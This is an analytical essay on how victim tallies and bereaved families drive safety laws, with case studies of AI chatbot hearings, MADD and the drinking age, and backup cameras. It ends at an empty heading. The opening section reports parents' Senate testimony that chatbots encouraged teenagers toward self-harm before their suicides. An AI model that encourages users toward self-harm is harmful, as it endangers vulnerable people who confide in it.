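# Victim counts, bereaved families and the agenda for AI safety regulation

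## How a count of the dead becomes a demand for a law

On September 16, 2025, Megan Garcia of Florida and Matthew Raine of California told a US Senate subcommittee about their teenage sons, who had died by suicide after months of conversation with AI chatbots. Each parent blamed the company behind the chatbot and had sued it, and both hoped Congress would spare other families the same loss. Their testimony is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

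Families have made similar appeals for decades, about drunk drivers, reversing cars, a regional airline and a childhood vaccine, often citing a count of other victims. Legislators have often responded by passing a law, though that does not show the law was a good one. Bereaved families can already testify about chatbots, but no family can yet testify about a pandemic engineered with AI or about AI systems that escaped human control. These are catastrophic risks, meaning they could cause mass death or comparable damage. They are the dangers many researchers fear most from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Victim-led campaigns for AI safety rules may bring protection that would otherwise have come late or never, but they may also lead legislators to focus on harms with visible victims at the expense of risks that so far have none.

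### What a victim tally is for

A victim tally is a running public count of the people killed or injured by a single cause. Campaigners, families or journalists keep it, sometimes because no government agency does. It can be a database, a wall of photographs or a number repeated in speeches. People use it to give evidence of a problem, put pressure on officials and remember the dead.

All of these uses appeared at the Senate hearing. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, offered the deaths as evidence, calling them "just the tip of the iceberg." He backed this with polling in which three in four teenagers had used AI companions. That figure measures exposure, but not how many of those teenagers came to harm or how many would have done so without a chatbot, which is the base rate. Senator Richard Durbin described the pressure on lawmakers.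 He said conservative and liberal members of the Judiciary Committee had voted together on children's online safety because families came and told their stories, and "what was an issue far away came close to home." Garcia and Raine also simply remembered their sons. Garcia's son had wanted to build rockets, and Raine's was such a prankster that friends at first thought the news of his death was another joke.

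These uses conflict. Good evidence requires leaving out doubtful cases and removing old ones if investigators find another cause, while pressure works better with a large number and sympathetic cases. Nobody who keeps a memorial wants to tell a family that their child has been removed from it. A mother who testified as Jane Doe said of children, "They're not data points." She was speaking about the companies, but a researcher who asks a grieving family for dates, product versions and a medical history may well meet the same objection.

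Reports of suicides tend to lead to further suicides, as Kuran and Sunstein (1999) note in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. They also describe how charities' seasonal appeals helped spread the belief that suicides surge around Christmas, although the American rate between Thanksgiving and New Year is normal or slightly low. The charities had an honorable purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein allow that the money raised may have saved more lives than were lost because of the publicity.

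A count also depends on who holds the records. Garcia testified that the company behind her son's chatbot had claimed his last messages as trade secrets, and that she had still not seen them. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) called the harm a "growing epidemic." A few known deaths cannot establish that the rate is rising, and the companies hold much of the information that could test the claim. In written answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) argued that no company should be able to conceal evidence of harm to children, a demand that makes sense even to someone who doubts there is an epidemic.

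### Getting onto the agenda

Legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time. Political scientists use the term "agenda setting" for the process by which some problems get that attention. The best-known account comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes. Kingdon described three streams of activity. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' notice. The policy stream consists of solutions, many of which specialists have promoted for years. The politics stream includes the party makeup of government, the preferences of interest groups, and the national mood as elected officials read it. When the streams join, a window of opportunity opens, and people with a proposal ready can push it onto the agenda.

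A death count works mainly in the problem stream, by drawing policymakers' attention to a problem. It cannot supply a workable bill or a majority to pass one, so the bill that passes after a tragedy may be one that somebody drafted earlier for a somewhat different purpose.

Within the problem stream, Kingdon distinguished indicators, such as accident statistics, from focusing events, the crises and disasters that suddenly draw attention to a problem. Statistics alone often fail to get attention. In *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland defined focusing events precisely enough to measure them. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals possible future harm to one, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland found that these events differ greatly in their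 effects. Outrage at the visible damage from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were harder to see, led to less change in a policy area that was already polarized.

Deaths that happen one at a time, at home, don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and the public learned of the case only when his family sued months later. A tally may partly make up for this by presenting scattered deaths to officials and the public all at once. This is an inference from Birkland's definition, but DeLeo and colleagues offer some support for it. They see no sharp distinction between indicators and focusing events, since indicators that accumulate fast enough can push an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster does. They also cite research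 in which accumulated experience tended to open policy windows, while single events tended not to.

Public attention may not lead to a new law. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change the law, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. A new law also does not prove that anyone has learned from a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters give more money to existing programs without any review of whether those programs work.

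### Someone to blame

People still have to agree on what an event means. In a later paper, Birkland describes an event as a source of rhetorical devices that help advocates make more effective arguments. The political scientist Deborah Stone had identified the most important of those arguments in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). Stone argues that misfortune becomes a matter for policy when people come to see it as the result of human action and therefore as something human action could change.

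A textbook chapter, *Developing Causal Stories*, lists Stone's four kinds of story. In an accidental story, the harm comes from fate or nature, as with a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm. The chapter's examples include firms that put profit ahead of controlling pollution. In an inadvertent story, people acted on purpose but didn't foresee the result. In a mechanical story, a device or an organization does what its designers set it up to do.

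Much of the Senate hearing was spent trying to settle which story applied to chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, told an intentional story, in which companies knew exactly what they were doing and did it for profit. Jane Doe began with a mechanical story, in which the chatbot had urged her son to harm himself, but corrected herself mid-sentence: "or really in my mind, the people programming it."

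The choice matters because each story suggests a different remedy. After an accident, officials can offer sympathy and relief. Inadvertence suggests warnings or training, a badly designed machine suggests a design standard, and intent suggests penalties and lawsuits. Durbin's proposal at the hearing, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI companies in federal court over harms their systems cause. It makes most sense if the companies are to blame. Those who face blame have an incentive to call a disaster unforeseeable because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, doing so moves responsibility from people to chance.

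A causal story can succeed politically without being true. A story with a single culprit is easier to tell and legislate on than one with several partial causes. This is a particular problem with suicide, which rarely has only one cause. Attribution, the judgment that a particular product or act caused a particular harm, therefore needs to be checked separately from the politics.

### Identified and statistical lives

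Blame also comes much more easily once there is a victim. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, observe that the possibility of blaming someone is clear after a harm has happened and almost absent beforehand. They start from a passage in *The life you save may be your own*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1968). If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, Schelling wrote, the post office will fill up with small donations. But if hospitals will decline without a sales tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, few people will weep or write a check. The girl is an identified victim, with a name and a story, while the hospital patients are statistical victims, because some of them will die but nobody can say which.

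Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces Schelling's distinction to a quarrel between the US Air Force and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for it. In 1950 RAND analysts used a computer model to plan a bombing campaign against the Soviet Union. The model gave no weight to the lives of aircrews, and its plan called for swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force, with many former pilots in command, was furious, and RAND's economists began to ask how planners should weigh lives against equipment. Schelling, who later worked at RAND, set aside the question of what a given person's life is worth and asked what people would pay to reduce their own small chance of dying.

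In an example from Banzhaf, cleaner air in a city of one million lowers each resident's risk of early death by 1 in 500,000, so the expected number of deaths avoided is two. Suppose each resident would pay $10 for the improvement, a figure added here for illustration. Dividing $10 by 1/500,000 gives a "value of a statistical life" of $5 million. Government agencies routinely use such values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. But nobody will ever know which two residents the cleaner air saved, so no parent will lobby for it on their behalf.

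Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to favor identified victims. Jenni and Loewenstein cite Douglas MacLean's complaint that heroic rescues defy economic sense and Allan Gibbard's reply that it is immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved. Gibbard's argument does not easily apply to a tally of deaths, because the people on it, unlike Schelling's girl, can no longer be saved. A law named after a dead child can save only people whom nobody can yet identify, so its justification must depend on how many of them there are and whether the law would protect them.

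### Availability cascades

People who lack figures tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, described how this can spread through a society in an availability cascade, in which a claim about a risk gains plausibility because more and more people repeat it. Some repeat it because they assume that others know more than they do. Others keep their doubts to themselves for fear of disapproval, so skeptics hear fewer and fewer people who agree with them. Kuran and Sunstein call this silencing of doubts an unavailability cascade. It is likely to be stronger when the claim comes from a bereaved parent, because questioning the claimed cause can sound like questioning the parent's grief.

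They call people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". The term covers victims' groups, but also businesses that publicize exceptionally large damage awards to win limits on lawsuits. These groups often use congressional hearings. A group supplies members of Congress with information, the members hold a hearing, and the group testifies in front of the press.

Their main example was Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers had built around a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began to organize her neighbors. She urged them to report every suspected abnormality to doctors and officials, even a few extra pimples, which helped build pressure but produced poor evidence. Her group took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol. "It was a way of keeping us in the news," she wrote. In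 1980 the press reported a small study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The study had not been peer reviewed, and scientists later rejected it. President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. That same year Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting such a law before the story broke, so Kingdon's policy stream already contained a proposal.

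Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had shown the site to have posed a significant risk to anyone. Later research makes that verdict look too confident. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, followed 6,181 people and found that their overall death rate did not differ from that of the state or the county. But Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, pointed out that the same data showed raised numbers of deaths from heart attacks and external causes, and that nobody had measured exposure before 1978. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents*, found a significantly higher risk of premature birth among children born there before the relocation. These findings don't vindicate the chromosome study, but they do mean that the leading example of a mistaken scare was partly about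 something real, which researchers took three decades to discover.

Kuran and Sunstein thought some such campaigns were useful because they break through public apathy about a serious problem that no individual could have raised alone. For the harmful ones, they proposed more peer review, more cost-benefit analysis, and better insulation of civil servants from public alarm. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a response to Sunstein's work on risk, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that risk regulation also endorses some contested cultural values over others, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. The objection has some force, but it applies to what a society should do about a risk, not to whether a vaccine or a chatbot caused a particular injury, which is a question of fact.

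### Questions for each campaign

A campaign can be right about the cause and wrong about the remedy, or the reverse, so it helps to take the questions separately.

- What did people count, and who did the counting? A total means little without a rule for inclusion and some idea of how many people faced the risk.
- Was the attribution right? This covers both the individual cases and the general claim, and it usually turns on the base rate.
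- Did the rule fit the cause? One test is whether the new law, had it been in force earlier, would have prevented the deaths that inspired it.
- What did the campaign gain? The fair comparison is with what would probably have happened anyway, since many death rates were already falling when a law arrived.
- What did it distort? Costs may fall on people who never appear at a hearing, and a rule that carries a victim's name can be hard to repeal.
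- What happened to risks that had no victims to show?

The last question is the hardest to answer, because the neglect of one risk does not prove displacement, meaning that another risk gained attention or law at its expense. In Kingdon's account, a problem can also fail because it lacks a workable bill or majority support. It would then have failed even if no grieving parent had come to Washington about another risk.

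## Drunk driving: Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the drinking age

A bereaved mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), an American nonprofit, in 1980. A federal report had already estimated in 1968 that alcohol contributed to 800,000 crashes and 25,000 deaths a year. But the historian Barron Lerner writes in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* that the public paid attention only when victims began to tell their stories. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross, in *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem*, similarly describes the early 1980s as a time when people began to interpret the facts differently, though the facts had changed little.

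### From one death to a federal law

On May 3, 1980, a drunk driver lost control of his car in Fair Oaks, California, and killed Cari Lightner, a 13-year-old on her way to a church carnival. *MADD founder's daughter killed by drunk driver* (HISTORY.com, 2009) reports that he had a record of arrests for intoxication and that police had arrested him less than a week earlier over another drunk-driving hit-and-run. Cari's mother, Candy Lightner, started MADD, and other grieving mothers joined her. The group held its first national press conference in Washington that October.

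MADD had about a hundred local chapters by the end of 1982 and 320 by 1985, according to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. A 1983 television film told Lightner's story. Chapters held candlelight vigils for the dead. MADD also monitored the courts and eventually published a national report to press for proper sentences. Reporters told Low (2004), who wrote a dissertation on MADD and the press, that they found MADD's version of the drunk-driving story very attractive. In the early 1970s John Volpe, a former transportation secretary, had felt lucky if one television camera came to a hearing on drunk driving and stayed ten minutes. When he chaired President Reagan's commission on the subject, four cameras came to its first hearing and two stayed all day.

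*Politics, Policy Analysis, and the Passage of the National Minimum Drinking Age Act*, by the economist Darren Grant (2011), includes Volpe's recollection and is the fullest account of what followed. About thirty states had lowered their drinking ages in the early 1970s, and many had begun to raise them again before MADD existed. Teenagers were driving across state lines to drink legally and then driving home, and campaigners called these lines "blood borders." MADD, the National Safety Council, an insurers' research institute and the National Transportation Safety Board asked for a national drinking age of 21. More than three-quarters of Americans agreed, according to a 1983 Gallup poll. Reagan at first objected to federal interference but changed his mind in June 1984 and signed the bill a month later.

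Under the law, any state that had not raised its drinking age to 21 by October 1986 would lose highway construction money. South Dakota sued and lost in the Supreme Court, and by the end of 1988 every state had complied. Congress used a similar incentive in 2000 to get states to adopt a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per deciliter, which MADD had also lobbied for. Every state now has that limit except Utah, which has a stricter one.

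The proposed drinking-age laws would not have stopped the driver who killed Cari Lightner, whose death started the campaign, from buying alcohol legally. The driver was 46, according to the encyclopedia article *Mothers Against Drunk Driving*. An ignition lock, which stops the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, would have been more relevant. Many states now require these locks on the cars of convicted drunk drivers.

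### What the death figure counts

"Drunk driving killed 11,904 people in 2024," MADD announced in *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*. The number comes from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), NHTSA counts a death as "alcohol-impaired" if at least one driver in the crash had a blood-alcohol level of 0.08 or higher, but it warns that the term does not mean alcohol caused the crash.

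"Alcohol-related" is an older, broader label that covers deaths in crashes where anyone involved had any measurable alcohol, including the death of a drunk pedestrian hit by a sober driver. For 2019, NHTSA reported 14,219 deaths in alcohol-involved crashes and 10,196 alcohol-impaired deaths, so the broad count was 39 percent higher. MADD's announcement about 2024 used the narrow number but called the crashes "alcohol-related" in its subheading.

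Both counts are partly estimates, because police often do not test drivers. NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* (2026) reports known test results for only 36 percent of the 55,620 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024. The share was 58 percent for drivers who died and 18 percent for those who survived. Mississippi had results for 8 percent of its drivers and Montana for 86 percent.

NHTSA fills the gaps by multiple imputation. A statistical model learns from the drivers with known results how blood alcohol varies with the time and type of crash, the vehicle, and the driver's age, sex, seat-belt use and past violations. The most important predictor is the investigating officer's opinion about whether the driver had been drinking. The model then assigns each untested driver several plausible values, and analysts average the results. This is much better than assuming that untested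 drivers were sober. But the share of drivers with known results has fallen from 49 percent in 2015, so the annual figure now depends more on the model.

The 2024 figures show how far the count is from a count of deaths that alcohol caused:

- All traffic deaths: 39,254.
- Deaths in crashes where a driver had any measurable alcohol: 13,932.
- Deaths in crashes where a driver was at 0.08 or above: 11,904.
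- NHTSA estimates, in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), that alcohol is a causal factor in 94 percent of crashes with a driver at 0.08 or above. Applying that share to the deaths gives 11,904 × 0.94, or about 11,190.

By this estimate, MADD's figure is too high by 714. But it leaves out 2,028 deaths in crashes where the drinking driver had a blood alcohol level below 0.08, and even these smaller amounts can cause crashes. If alcohol contributed to a little over a third of those deaths, the two errors would cancel out.

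The 94 percent figure is uncertain. It implies that drivers over the limit are about 17 times as likely to crash as they would be sober, since only 6 in 100 of their crashes would have happened anyway. But drunk drivers differ from sober ones in other ways. Among drivers killed in cars and light trucks in 2024, 64 percent of those over the limit had not been wearing a seat belt, compared with 41 percent of those with no alcohol in their blood. Some of the drunk drivers would have survived the same crash if they had been wearing one.

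MADD's total is therefore about right as an estimate of deaths to which alcohol contributed, but it is a poorer guide to who died. In 2024, 61 percent of the dead were the drunk drivers themselves and 12 percent were their passengers. People in other vehicles made up 16 percent. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle, the group to which Cari Lightner belonged, made up 11 percent. A vigil for a child killed on her way to a carnival commemorates a real drunk-driving death, but most of the people in the annual figure were in the drunk driver's vehicle.

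### Did the drinking age save lives?

When Reagan signed the 1984 law, he said that teenage driving deaths had fallen by 31 percent in Michigan after the state raised its drinking age. A study by Alexander Wagenaar gives the same figure for the fall in crashes in which police reported that a driver aged 18 to 20 had been drinking. Police reports of drinking can be unreliable, so Wagenaar also used an indirect measure of alcohol crashes, which fell by 18 percent. In Maine, the indirect measure fell by 19 percent, but crashes in which police reported drinking rose slightly. Grant found that in the congressional hearings, supporters of the law cited only the 31 percent fall, while opponents cited only the rise in Maine.

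A government-published review, *Alcohol Research and Social Policy*, describes the science behind the law as firm. Grant thinks the science was thin and that the most prominent people who used it overstated it. An advocacy group that wants 18-year-olds to be able to buy alcohol paid for his research, which is a reason to check his conclusions against other work.

The best-known evidence for the law is Carpenter and Dobkin's *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (2011). The study uses changes in states' drinking ages in the 1970s and 1980s, and a method called regression discontinuity. People a few weeks short of their 21st birthday are very like people a few weeks past it, except that the older ones can legally buy alcohol, so a sudden jump in the death rate at the birthday is probably an effect of legal access. According to Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing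 the Drinking Age* (2011), both kinds of evidence suggested that lowering the age to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 people in the affected age group, or about 1,000 among the roughly 13 million Americans of those ages.

The birthday comparison can't rule out that young people might take more risks whenever they first gain legal access to alcohol, in which case a higher drinking age would postpone some deaths without preventing them. Canada's drinking age is 18 or 19, depending on the province, and Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman, in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control*, found that it also significantly lowers death rates among young men, with a much smaller effect among women. This makes it more likely that legal access to alcohol causes some deaths among young men, but it doesn't show that waiting until 21 makes them safer afterward.

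The strongest challenge came from Miron and Tetelbaum, in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009). They compared traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds in every state before and after its drinking age changed, using data from 1976 to 2005. They controlled for nationwide changes from year to year, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, seat-belt laws and beer taxes. At first they found, as earlier researchers had, that a drinking age of 21 was associated with fewer deaths. The fall was about 11 percent, or 8 percent after they controlled for miles driven and 0.08 blood-alcohol laws.

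They then split the states by when each raised its drinking age. In states that did so after 1984, under federal pressure, the estimated fall in deaths was less than 1 percent. In states that did so before 1984, deaths fell by about 17 percent in the year of the change, but within two years the estimated fall had shrunk to about 5 percent, which could have been chance.

Miron and Tetelbaum concluded that the federal law had done little or nothing, but their own figures do not quite support this. The margin of error on their estimate for the late-adopting states runs from about 8 percent fewer deaths to about 6 percent more, which includes the effect most other researchers have found. Grant calculates that later studies using similar methods, including Miron and Tetelbaum's, found an average reduction of 6 or 7 percent. The higher drinking age probably saved lives, but far fewer than Reagan's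 figures suggested.

A law probably works better in the states that choose it, because their voters already care about the problem, their police are more likely to enforce the law, and they often adopt other measures at the same time. At a 1986 hearing, Representative Nancy Johnson asked government auditors how they could separate the effect of the drinking age from that of groups like MADD, which were springing up everywhere. An auditor replied that this was "the beauty of the control group," but the comparison states also had groups like MADD. Through publicity and changed attitudes, the campaign itself may have saved some of the lives credited to early drinking-age laws. Grant reports the same pattern for 0.08 laws, with larger falls in the states that adopted them before Congress intervened.

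Drunk-driving deaths have fallen by almost 44 percent since 1982, according to *State of Drunk Driving Fatalities in America* (2026), from a distiller-funded group. The laws' contribution is harder to determine. Miron and Tetelbaum point out that deaths per mile driven had been falling since the 1920s, and that among 15- to 24-year-olds the latest decline began around 1969, well before the federal law. They list air bags, seat belts, antilock brakes and better medical care as other likely causes. NHTSA credits the drinking age with saving 21,887 lives through 2002, and seat belts with saving 404,000 between 1975 and 2019. The drinking age affects only one age group and the periods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safety equipment did much more to reduce road deaths overall.

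Safer cars also protect sober people, though, and total traffic deaths have fallen by only 5 percent since 1991. The two declines are measured from different years, but the difference between them is large enough to suggest that something specific to drinking also changed. An aging population could explain part of that change. In 2024, 28 percent of drivers aged 21 to 24 in fatal crashes were over the limit, compared with 7 percent of those aged 75 or older, so drunk driving would decline somewhat as the country aged even without new laws.

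### Blaming the driver

Two sociologists thought the attention to drunk drivers was itself a distortion. Joseph Gusfield made the general argument in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), which came out too early to be a response to MADD's success. Most people know someone who drives after drinking and gets home safely, and courts often treated the offense lightly, yet in public debate the offender was a "killer drunk," an image Gusfield called a myth. Road deaths have many causes, and people who blame them on one driver's morals may not ask whether the car could have protected its occupants or whether the driver had another way home from the bar.

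In *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem* (1988), Craig Reinarman criticized MADD's causal story, its account of who is to blame. He argued that MADD's emphasis on individual offenders suited the politics of the Reagan years and placed few demands on the companies that made and sold alcohol. Lerner describes a broader coalition that combined the protest methods of the civil rights and women's movements with a conservative interest in crime and victims' rights.

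NHTSA's data support the critics on one point. Only 6 percent of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had been convicted of drunk driving in the previous five years. Drivers like the man who killed Cari Lightner, who had several previous arrests, are not typical, and punishing repeat offenders more harshly would not address most of the problem. But most of these drivers had drunk heavily. About two-thirds of alcohol-impaired deaths involved a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 or above, nearly twice the legal limit.

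The charge that MADD spared the alcohol business is only partly fair. A drinking age restricts sales, and restaurant and beverage groups testified against it. It also burdens millions of young adults who would never drive drunk. More than a hundred college presidents and other officials later signed a call to reconsider the drinking age, without success. Lightner came to think that MADD had gone too far against alcohol, which is nearly the opposite of Reinarman's complaint. She told *The Washington Times* in 2002 that MADD had become "far more neo-prohibitionist" than she had wanted.

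Gusfield's point about cars and roads is harder to rebut for the 1980s, but legislators might have done no more about either without MADD.

### Moving the remedy into the car

MADD eventually turned to vehicle technology. Victims and survivors have campaigned since 2006 for vehicles that can detect a drunk driver, according to a toolkit from MADD (2025). In 2021, Congress included a provision named after the Abbas family in its infrastructure law. It directed NHTSA to require new passenger cars to detect impairment without the driver having to do anything, and to prevent or limit driving when they detect it. NHTSA had until November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years.

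NHTSA has not issued the rule. It told Congress in February 2026 that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the limit, and it gave no date for a rule. Its main worry was false alarms. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so if every car had a detector that was right 99.9 percent of the time, the detectors would still be wrong about 227 million times a year. NHTSA's report says "millions to tens of millions," which seems too low. NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If the detectors were equally accurate for drunk and sober drivers, nearly two out of three alarms would be for sober drivers.

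MADD's chief government affairs officer, Stephanie Manning, told Carrier Management (2026) that many kinds of detection technology already exist but carmakers have not deployed them as MADD would like. One bill in Congress would offer a $45 million prize to speed up progress. MADD also cites an insurance institute's estimate that the law will save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in force. That is about five-sixths of the 2024 death toll, so the estimate can hold only if nearly every car has a detector and the detectors rarely fail.

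Opponents call the device a "kill switch" and fear government surveillance, although MADD (2026) replies that the law authorizes neither tracking nor remote shutdown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule, the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench reported in *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that would cut off the money and provide only that the transportation secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then voted 34 to 27 to advance the spending bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

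## Children killed by reversing cars: a count the government did not keep

MADD could take its yearly death toll from federal statistics, but parents whose children had been killed by reversing cars had no such figure. The government's main database of fatal crashes covers only public roads, and most of these deaths happen elsewhere, typically in driveways. NHTSA uses the term "backover" for a crash in which a reversing vehicle hits someone outside it. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the regulation that put a camera in every new American car, NHTSA conceded that its traditional methods could not give it a complete picture of the problem.

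### A list made from news reports

Kids and Cars, a nonprofit led by Janette Fennell, compiled its own list from news reports and families' accounts. It counted children who had died in any "non-traffic" incident, a wider category than backovers. In 2007, while Congress was considering a law, the group had counted more than 1,350 such deaths since 2000, including at least 227 that year, according to Consumer Reports' *Passage of child auto safety measure praised*.

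The cases on this list were easier to attribute than drunk-driving deaths. Investigators can establish that a reversing car killed a toddler without knowing a base rate, although it may be hard to say whether the driver could have seen the child.

The list was weaker evidence of a trend, because it could also grow when reporters took more interest in backovers or more families heard of the group. Supporters of the law said that backovers had "increased dramatically," but there was no official series to check the list against. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA who was then president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told a Senate subcommittee that the government had failed to gather the information it needed to protect children (Public Citizen, 2007).

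### A law with a child's name

Cameron Gulbransen was two years old when he died in October 2002. His father was backing an SUV into the driveway because the street tended to fill with children and people walking dogs in the mornings. *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis* (Sunstein, 2019) reports that he checked his mirrors and looked over his shoulder but did not see his son.

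Kids and Cars' *Safe Guards Protecting Children in and Around Vehicles Becomes Law* records that the Gulbransens were among the bereaved relatives who worked for a law. Representative Jan Schakowsky introduced the bill in February 2007. The House passed it by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, ProPublica's legislative record shows, so no member had to vote on the record. President Bush signed it as the *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* on February 28, 2008.

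Congress gave NHTSA three years to improve drivers' view behind new vehicles. It allowed mirrors, sensors, cameras or other technology, but did not say how to weigh safety against cost. The Congressional Budget Office had suggested this would cost about $350 a car, or more than $5 billion a year. Sunstein found no sign that anyone in Congress had formally compared costs with benefits. When he asked a senator who had been in office at the time, the senator "had no idea" what he was talking about. He sees the law as an example of the availability heuristic.

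NHTSA proposed a camera rule in December 2010 but missed its February 2011 deadline to finalize it. The act let the transportation secretary set a new date by notifying two congressional committees, and the secretary did so four times, finally choosing January 2015. The last extension was meant to give investigators time to study backovers by cars that already had cameras, but they found only two such cases. Families sued over the delay. NHTSA published the rule in April 2014, after deciding it would learn little by waiting longer, and gave carmakers until May 2018 to comply fully.

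If NHTSA had met the original deadline and allowed the same four years, every new car would have had a camera about three years sooner. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 13 to 15 deaths over the life of each year's new cars. At that rate, the delay led to about 40 more deaths. The true figure may be higher, because fewer cars had cameras in the earlier years.

### What the official count found

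The U.S. Congress also ordered a public database of deaths and injuries in non-traffic events. NHTSA now collects these cases through its Not-in-Traffic Surveillance system. The data behind the camera rule start in 2007, before the act became law, so Congress may have reinforced a change already under way.

NHTSA combined these cases with its road data and estimated that backovers killed 267 people a year and injured about 15,000. Cars and light trucks, the vehicles covered by the act, accounted for 210 of the deaths. The campaigners were right that young children were in particular danger. Children under five made up 82 of those 210 deaths, or 39 percent, but only 7 percent of the population. More than half of the 82 were one year old.

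The official data also showed that 61 of the 210 people killed were aged 70 or over, and a list of children could not have included them. NHTSA's detailed investigations had given a different impression, because 51 of the 58 backovers in them involved children. The agency acknowledged that its selection of cases, like media reports, might overrepresent children and the elderly.

Backovers by light vehicles killed about 90 children aged 10 or under each year. Backovers therefore probably accounted for fewer than half of the 227 deaths that Kids and Cars counted in 2007, although the two counts cover different periods and may use different age limits.

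Congress had also singled out disabled people for protection. NHTSA could identify a victim's disability in only three cases over four years, one of them fatal. But it searched only its two road-crash databases, which miss many backovers, so this count is a poor measure of how often disabled people are hit in driveways.

Advocates and officials still sometimes presented the numbers badly. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the rule with a figure of 210 deaths a year and said that children under five accounted for 31 percent. Those figures imply 65 children, but the 31 percent applies to a larger total of 267 deaths, so the correct number is 82. The Center for Effective Government's *White House Finalizes Long-Overdue Rule to Prevent Kids from Being Hurt* says that backovers injure or kill 50 children under 15 every week. That is about 2,600 a year, which is consistent with NHTSA's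 estimates, but fewer than two of those 50 children die.

Even so, this is a good example of what a victim tally can achieve. Kids and Cars drew attention to deaths that federal statistics had largely missed, and NHTSA then produced a count that anyone could use to check the campaign's claims, including how many lives cameras would save.

### How many lives a camera saves

NHTSA tested drivers by placing an object with a picture of a child on it behind their cars without warning. When the object popped up directly behind the car, every driver without a camera hit it. Many drivers with cameras also hit it, including more than half in most of the test groups. Sensors were less effective than cameras because drivers tended to ignore the warning or pause briefly and then keep reversing. Extra mirrors did not help anyone avoid the object in 20 tests.

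The agency then estimated the number of lives that cameras could save:

- Investigators reviewed 50 real backovers and judged that a driver who responded perfectly to a camera could have avoided 76 to 90 percent of them, depending on the width of the camera's view.
- In the experiments, a camera enabled drivers to avoid the object 37 percent of the time.
- Multiplying these figures gives 0.76 × 0.37 = 28 percent and 0.90 × 0.37 = 33 percent.
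- Applied to 210 deaths, that means 58 to 69 lives saved each year once every vehicle on the road has a camera, which NHTSA expected by about 2054.

On these averages, a camera would prevent about one in three deaths like Cameron's. The estimate depends on investigations that mostly involved children, so it might differ for an elderly person who has fallen behind a car.

Early insurance data were less encouraging. An insurers' research group found no significant difference in claims between Mercedes-Benz vehicles with and without cameras. Mazdas with cameras had significantly more collision claims than those without, but fewer expensive injury claims, which might mean that they hit fewer pedestrians. NHTSA replied that backovers are a tiny share of all claims and that the Mercedes data did not show whether a car had been in reverse. The objection is fair, but it leaves experiments as the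 agency's main evidence that cameras save lives.

Many carmakers were already installing cameras. Honda had made them standard in 94 percent of its vehicles by 2013, and NHTSA projected that 73 percent of new vehicles would have them by 2018 even without the rule. The agency therefore counted only the effect on the remaining 27 percent, estimating that the rule would prevent 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries each year.

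Some of those carmakers may have acted because they expected a rule. NHTSA calculated that the share might have been only 59 percent without the act and the rulemaking. In that case the campaign saved more lives than the main estimate suggests, but it cost car buyers more.

### The cost of each life

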